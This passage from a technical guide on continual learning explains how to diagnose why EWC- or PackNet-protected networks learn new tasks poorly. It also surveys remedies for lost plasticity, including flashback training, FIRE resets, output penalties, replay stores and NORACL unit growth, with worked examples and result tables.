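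A large model can also run out of trainable parts. In the brain-scan model, about 58% of the modules remained trainable after four domains. If the next four domains froze the same share of the remaining modules, about 34% would still be trainable. EWC-LoRA's decay factor keeps its penalty from growing without limit, but it weakens protection for the earliest tasks. These tests of protected models covered at most 20 tasks, so it remains uncertain how long a pretrained model can keep learning under either freezing or a penalty.

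## Finding out why new tasks are learned badly, and correcting it

A protected network may learn a new task badly because the constraint holds its weights in place, because earlier training left them in a poor state for learning, or because the task is hard for any network of that size. Lowering the penalty strength helps only with the first problem.

### Three training runs

To find the cause, save a copy of the current weights and train on the new task in three ways:

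1. Train a fresh network of the same size, with new random weights, on the new task alone.
2. Train from the current weights with the constraint off. For a penalty, set λ to 0. For PackNet, let every weight train.
3. Train from the current weights with the constraint on.

All three runs need the same data and number of steps, and each needs a well-chosen step size. The drop in accuracy from run 1 to run 2 is due to starting from the current weights, and the drop from run 2 to run 3 is due to the constraint. Two invented cases end with the same accuracy for different reasons.

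| | Fresh network | Constraint off | Constraint on | Lost to starting weights | Lost to constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Case 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In case 1, the constraint causes almost all of the loss, so a weaker or different constraint could recover most of it. In case 2, 15 of the 25 lost points remain when λ is 0, so no choice of λ on this task can recover them.

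The constraint may still account for some of those 15 points, because it also shaped the current weights during earlier tasks. This can be tested by fine-tuning a second network through the whole sequence without protection, then starting run 2 from its weights. If that run reaches 0.93 on the new task, the earlier protection produced the poor starting point. If it also stops at 0.80, sequential training alone was enough to produce it. The test requires the old data, so it is mainly practical during development.

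If the fresh network also does badly, the protection method is not the main problem. The task may need more data, a larger network or better training settings. In the muscle-signal experiments, for example, shuffling the examples removed most of the difficulty.

Each run should include accuracy on both the training and test data. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* distinguishes a network that can no longer fit new data from one that fits them but generalises poorly. With a shared head, it also helps to score each run with predictions restricted to the new task's classes. Otherwise run 3 may look worse only because its network confuses new classes with old ones, which the fresh network has never seen.

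### A further run for masks

One can tell whether a task under PackNet suffers from too few free weights or from unsuitable frozen ones by training a fresh network with only as many weights in each layer as the mask leaves free.

Suppose the full fresh network reaches 0.95, the limited one 0.88 and PackNet 0.80. The shortage of weights then accounts for 7 points of the loss and the frozen weights for 8. Freeing more weights would help with the shortage, and selecting which frozen weights the new task uses would help with the other 8 points. If PackNet instead reaches 0.91, the frozen weights are useful, and only the shortage needs correcting.

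### Loss of plasticity without any protection

Sequential training can make a network worse at learning even when nothing protects the old tasks. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites Ash and Adams (2020) for the finding that networks trained in stages often generalise worse than networks trained from scratch. In a typical "warm start" test, a network trains on 10% of a dataset and then on all of it. The second stage includes the old data, so forgetting cannot explain the shortfall.

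Researchers first attributed the loss of plasticity to inactive units, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), which cites Dohare and colleagues (2024) among others. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input gets no gradient, so the new task's loss cannot reactivate it. The usual measure divides a unit's average activation by the average for its layer and counts the unit as dormant if the result is below a threshold. For example, a unit that averages 0.004 in a layer that averages 0.5 scores 0.008, so it is dormant at a threshold of 0.01.

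Large weights can also slow learning. Normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights before them, and *SingularClip* (2026) explains that doubling such weights leaves the outputs unchanged but halves the gradient. With plain gradient descent, each step is then half as long while the weights are twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter as big. Weights tend to grow during training, so the slowdown gets worse over a long sequence of tasks.

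*Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes another change, in which a network's internal representations slowly collapse into fewer dimensions. It treats this as separate from forgetting.

*Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) compared several proposed signs of plasticity loss on the same runs and found that some did not track it reliably. On a long sequence of ImageNet tasks, the size of the weights depended more on the type of network than on the method used to preserve plasticity. Small weights can even be a bad sign, because weight decay shrinks the weights of dormant units, which receive no gradient to counteract it.

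The choice of activation function matters more in sequential training than in joint training. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* compared ReLU with leaky versions, which multiply negative values by a slope instead of setting them to zero. On split CIFAR-100, a leaky version with a randomly varying slope reached 73.7% in joint training, against 72.1% for ReLU. The gap was much wider in class-incremental training, at 33.0% against 24.4%. Slopes of about 0.6 to 0.9 worked best. With slopes near zero, about 45% of the units were inactive.

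Abrupt task changes may also exaggerate the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* found that this loss was milder when tasks changed gradually, and that mixing or interpolating between successive tasks reduced it.

### Why EWC does not cure it and may hide it

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* also tested whether EWC restores plasticity. The table gives average accuracy (%) while the networks were learning each task, so it does not measure forgetting. The random-label tasks require a network to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,200 digits.

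| Method | Permuted MNIST: ReLU | Permuted MNIST: leaky ReLU | Random labels: ReLU | Random labels: leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 78.9 | 84.1 | 20.0 | 91.5 |
| Pull toward initial weights (L2 Init) | 93.4 | 91.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Resets of inactive units | 85.7 | 89.4 | 14.7 | 100.0 |
| EWC | 53.9 | 58.4 | 12.1 | 22.8 |

EWC made learning worse in all four columns. The size of the drop depends partly on the penalty strengths tested, because EWC with a small enough λ would behave like fine-tuning. But none of the strengths tested restored plasticity, whereas L2 Init helped in every column.

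The difference arises because L2 Init pulls the weights toward their initial values, from which the network could learn well, while EWC pulls them toward the values they had after the last task, even if many units were already inactive by then.

EWC can also hide the problem of inactive units. The weights leading into an inactive unit have a Fisher value of zero, so EWC doesn't penalize changes to them. A measure of spare capacity based on importance then counts these weights as available, even though the new task cannot train them. An evaluator who sees many unimportant weights may conclude that the network has plenty of spare capacity, or may keep lowering λ when the inactive units are causing the poor learning.

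### Signs to watch during the sequence

The three runs take extra training, so it helps to have cheaper signs that show when to do them.

**Size of weight changes.** The relative change in a layer's weights during a task is the norm of the change divided by the norm of the weights before the task. If this shrinks over successive tasks in the protected network but not in a fine-tuned one, the constraint is the likely cause. If it shrinks in both, the tasks may share features, or both networks may be losing plasticity.

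**Share of important weights.** Raghunathan and colleagues give each weight a score of 1/(1 + λF), where F is its accumulated importance. A free weight scores 1, and a heavily protected one scores close to 0. They count a weight as locked if it scores below 0.1, and add up all the scores to get an effective number of plastic weights. If three weights have λF values of 0, 1 and 19, their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.05. One of the three is locked, and the effective number is 1.55.

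In the one-weight model, if the new task's curvature is 1, this score is the fraction of the distance to the new optimum that the weight finally moves. Real curvatures vary, so the score's trend over a sequence of tasks is more informative than its absolute value. Raghunathan and colleagues describe the score as a reduced learning rate, but a quadratic penalty has no effect while a weight is at its anchor.

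**Conflict between gradients.** The cosine of the angle between the old and new tasks' gradients, computed on a few examples of each, shows whether the tasks conflict. A negative cosine, such as −0.6 for gradients of (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), means that a small step for the new task raises the old task's loss. This test requires some old examples or a substitute. Strong conflict does not prove that a penalty is too strict, since joint training would also require a compromise.

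Measuring the share of dormant units on the new task's data, before and after training, reveals weights that an importance measure wrongly counts as available.

### Weaker penalties and easier transitions

If run 2 rules out the starting weights as the cause, lowering λ is the simplest correction. A decay factor, as in online EWC, has a similar effect on long sequences. Either change increases forgetting, and as the Doom experiments showed, new learning may not noticeably improve.

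Training on the hardest task first gives the network the most freedom to learn it. The evidence comes from PackNet, where tasks did worse the later they were trained. A running penalty also tightens over the sequence, so the same order may help there, but this is an inference. Choosing the order requires knowing the tasks in advance and being free to rearrange them. Smoothing the change from one task to the next requires less foresight, but it needs data from both tasks at the same time.

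### Learning the new task first and then merging

Mahmoodi, Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning*, give the new task an anchor of its own. Applied to online EWC, their method works as follows:

1. Train briefly on the new task from the old weights.
2. Save the resulting weights and compute their Fisher information on the new task.
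3. Return to the old weights and train again, with one penalty toward the old weights and another toward the weights saved in step 2.

A one-weight example shows how the extra penalty could help. Suppose the old anchor is 0 with an importance of 3, and the new task's loss is ½(w − 1)². Ordinary EWC with λ = 1 ends at w = 0.25. Without a penalty, step 1 can reach w = 1. A second penalty toward 1, with an importance of 1, then moves the final weight to 0.4. Lowering the old anchor's importance from 3 to 1.5 would give the same result.

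Mahmoodi and colleagues describe step 1 as putting rapid learning ahead of old knowledge, but their formula keeps the penalty that pulls weights toward their old values. With that penalty, the weight in the example would reach at most 0.25 in step 1, and the second penalty could not move the final weight any further. Any benefit in practice must come from something this model leaves out, such as interactions between weights.

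The measured gains for online EWC were small. The table gives final average accuracy (%) for networks trained from random weights, with task identity known or with a shared head.

| Method | CIFAR-10: known | CIFAR-10: shared head | CIFAR-100: known | CIFAR-100: shared head | TinyImageNet: known | TinyImageNet: shared head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online EWC | 68.3 | 19.5 | 59.3 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
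| Online EWC with flashback | 70.9 | 19.5 | 62.4 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 8.9 |
| Output penalty (LwF.MC) | 93.3 | 43.1 | 61.4 | 16.2 | 65.5 | 24.2 |
| Replay with output penalty (iCaRL) | 90.0 | 70.2 | 84.0 | 49.8 | 68.3 | 27.3 |

Flashback training added 1.8 to 3.0 points when task identity was known and at most 1.3 with a shared head. Some baselines, including both TinyImageNet figures for plain online EWC, come from earlier papers, so gains over them are less certain than gains from matched runs.

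The method needs no extra training time, because Mahmoodi and colleagues divide the usual number of epochs between the two stages. But it doubles the memory for anchors and importances, and adds another strength to tune. In a test with iCaRL, setting this strength to 0.001 raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.5%, while setting it to 1 lowered accuracy to 69.2%.

### Restoring the weights' ability to learn

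If run 2 does much worse than the fresh network, the weights or units need attention. Using a leaky activation function has almost no drawbacks when designing a new network, but switching to one in a trained network changes its outputs on old tasks.

Other methods limit how much the weights grow. Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, scale the weights down slightly at every training step, which improved results in warm-start and continual learning. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) cites earlier evidence that weight decay works well with layer normalisation. An ordinary EWC penalty would resist such shrinking, because it pulls the weights back towards their old, unscaled values. Weight decay and L2 Init also pull weights away from values that old tasks still need.

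L2 Init can harm new learning if the best weights lie far from the initial ones. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* reports that, on a sequence alternating hard and easy CIFAR-100 tasks, L2 Init cut the accuracy of a network using the paper's own activation function from 57.0% to 34.6%.

Han and colleagues' method, FIRE, partially resets the weights before new data arrive. It replaces each layer's weight matrix with the nearest one whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Such a matrix scales signals from different directions equally, which keeps more units active and prevents the representations from collapsing.

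For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 0.1 on the diagonal amplifies one input and almost blocks the other. The exact solution replaces both numbers with 1. FIRE approximates it by dividing the matrix by its overall size and then repeating the update

X ← 1.5X − 0.5X(XᵀX).

After five repetitions, the two numbers are about 1.00 and 0.37, so their ratio has fallen from 20 to about 2.7. Han and colleagues found that five repetitions were enough for strong gains, and the procedure added less than 1% to training time.

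In warm-start tests that began with 10% of the data, FIRE beat all the alternatives on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, though not on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer. When data arrived in ten stages, each full reset of the network caused a sharp drop in accuracy, while FIRE caused little or none. In a small language model, a full reset did worse than no reset because it erased too much useful knowledge.

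The main limitation is that Han and colleagues let the network keep training on old data, which could repair any damage from the reset. EWC and PackNet are mostly meant for cases where the old data are no longer available. Applying FIRE to every weight would also move important weights away from their EWC anchors or change the weights PackNet has frozen. With PackNet, resetting only the free weights would avoid this.

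Tousside, Mohr and Frochte (2026) combine protection with selective resets in *Group and Exclusive Sparse Regularization-based Continual Learning of CNNs*. They penalise changes to the filters that old tasks use, push unneeded filters toward zero and then reinitialise them for later tasks. They report that the penalty on changes worked satisfactorily by itself on a sequence of five tasks, but that on a sequence of 25 the network soon became poor at learning new ones. Their method adds two more penalty terms and may erase filters wrongly judged unimportant.

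### Penalising changed outputs

A penalty on changed outputs lets weights move as long as the network still gives its old answers. The system keeps a copy of the old network and adds the squared difference between the two networks' outputs to the loss.

In the network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, training on task A has left both weights at 0.5. Task B's loss is (w₁ − 1)². Suppose the system has stored task A's input (1, 1) and penalises any change from its old output of 1. The total loss is then

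(w₁ − 1)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²,

which training can reduce to zero at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. This solves both tasks, whereas EWC's diagonal penalty could not reach that solution at any λ.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on which inputs it uses. If the system has no old inputs, it may apply the penalty to task B's input (1, 0). The old output there is 0.5, so the penalty pulls w₁ back toward 0.5 and directly opposes the new task. Separate heads reduce this conflict because the network can preserve the old head's outputs on new data while the new head learns different ones. Even so, the old head's outputs on new data carry little information about old tasks if the old and new inputs look very different.

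In the table from Mahmoodi and colleagues, the output penalty LwF.MC beat online EWC by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet but only slightly on CIFAR-100. These are final averages, so they don't show how much of the advantage came from better new learning. Behavioural cloning provides more direct evidence, because it learned new robot-arm tasks faster than fine-tuning. These methods need memory for the old network or its stored outputs, and extra computation at each step if the old network has to run.

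### Keeping a small replay store

When rules allow it, keeping a small store of old examples is often the better correction, especially with a shared head, where weight penalties have little effect.

Mahmoodi and colleagues measured iCaRL's class-incremental accuracy at 65.9% on CIFAR-10 and 39.9% on CIFAR-100 with only 200 stored images in total, and at 78.1% and 57.1% with 5,120. The output penalty without stored images reached 43.1% and 16.2%. But iCaRL also replaces the trained head with a rule that picks the class whose stored examples have the most similar features, so replay may not account for the whole difference.

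The replay store can need much less memory than a penalty. At one byte per colour value, 200 CIFAR images need about 0.6 MB, while the anchors and importances for the network in these tests, which has about 11 million weights, need roughly 90 MB. But replay can slow new learning, as it did in Continual World, so the three training runs remain useful after switching to it.

### Adding units when the network is full

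NORACL, the method of Raghunathan and colleagues, starts with a small network and adds units during training. It protects old weights with online EWC and does not need the task identity. After each epoch, it checks every layer for two signals that determine when to add units.

The first signal is how many independent patterns a layer's units produce. The method records the units' outputs on a batch of examples, counts the singular values above 0.05 and divides by the number of units. A result near 1 means almost every unit contributes something different. The signal is on if the result is more than 90% of what it was at the end of the previous task. For example, if a layer scored 0.75 at the end of the previous task, the threshold is 0.675, so a score of 0.80 now turns the signal on.

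The second signal uses the Fisher information of the current task. It turns on when at least three quarters of a layer's weights have Fisher values above a running average from past tasks. This shows that the current task's loss is sensitive to those weights, but Raghunathan and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the weights are too important to change. Early in training, large errors could raise the Fisher values even if old tasks did not need the weights.

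If both signals are on, NORACL adds 40 × 0.125 = 5 units to the layer in the example. The new units' incoming weights point in different directions, and their outgoing weights start at zero, so the network's outputs do not change at first. The new weights have no importance yet, so they can change freely during training. The layer then waits three epochs before it can grow again.

Both signals contributed to the result. On ten permuted MNIST tasks, the full method reached 79.4% accuracy with 49,000 weights. With only the first signal, the network reached 81.2% but grew to 357,000 weights. With only the second, it reached 74.2% with 46,000 weights.

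**The 1/t analysis.** Raghunathan and colleagues use a simple memory task, in which each new task is one random pattern with a random label. In a network with M hidden units, EWC adds a share of the new association equal to

1 / (1 + t/M),

where t is the number of tasks. With 100 units, the share is about 0.99 at the first task, 0.5 at the hundredth and 0.09 at the thousandth. It therefore falls as 1/t only once the tasks outnumber the units, and a wider network postpones the decline. When NORACL adds units without any penalty, they take up the whole new association in this model, and the old weights stay unchanged.

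This analysis adds up the importance of all tasks, but the experiments use a moving average, with 90% weight on the old value and 10% on the new one. If every task has the same importance F, the average is 0.10F after one task, 0.65F after ten and 0.99F after fifty. Because the average levels off near F, the 1/t formula does not directly explain the experimental results.

The researchers imagined a developer who expects five permuted MNIST tasks and chooses a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, but then gets 50 tasks. They compared this fixed network with NORACL, which started at the same size, and with a fixed network of 75 and 32 units, which matched NORACL's largest final size. All three used EWC.

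NORACL overtook the larger fixed network after fewer than ten tasks and finished with the highest average accuracy over all tasks, about 48%. This is low compared with the result of Ritter and colleagues, who stayed above 90% on as many tasks with a larger network and the Kronecker-factored matrix. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that a large fixed network would probably beat NORACL if its designer knew how many tasks to expect. The final average does not show how well NORACL learned the late tasks.

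In a 100-task version of the experiment, NORACL was more accurate than the larger fixed network, although both ended with a similar effective number of plastic weights. The researchers suggest that fresh units are more useful than weights left over from earlier training. Inactive units could also explain part of the difference, because the measure counts their weights as plastic.

Growth helped less when tasks had more in common. On rotated MNIST, NORACL scored 74.9% with 22% fewer weights than the largest fixed network, which scored 75.2%. So far the method has worked only in small, fully connected networks, in one case on top of a frozen image classifier. Extending it to convolutional or attention layers would require a way to add filters or attention heads. The network also keeps growing, and the method requires regular measurements during training.

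### From symptom to correction

| Symptom | Likely cause | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| The fresh network also does badly | Hard task, scarce data, small network or poor settings | Improve the data order and settings, then try a larger network |
| Accuracy is good with the constraint off and poor with it on | Penalty too strong | Lower λ, then try penalising outputs |
| Accuracy is poor even with the constraint off | Loss of plasticity | Check for inactive units and growing weights, then reset only unimportant weights |
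| Training accuracy is good but test accuracy is below the fresh network's | Poor warm start | Partial reinitialisation, if old data are available |
| PackNet matches a fresh network with equally few free weights, but both trail the full one | Too few free weights | Prune more after each task or add units |
| PackNet does worse than that limited network | Unsuitable frozen weights | Let the task choose which frozen weights to use |
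| Weight changes shrink only in the protected network | Accumulated importance | Add a decay factor, or add units if old tasks must stay fully protected |
| Many units are inactive | ReLU units that receive no gradient | Reset those units; use a leaky activation in the next network |
| Gradients conflict and joint training also does badly | Tasks need different weights | Give tasks separate heads, adapters or units |
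| Training swings or diverges with a strong penalty | Step size too large for the total curvature | Lower the step size or apply the penalty as a separate averaging step |
| The network recognises new classes but confuses them with old ones | No old examples to compare with new ones | Keep a small replay store |
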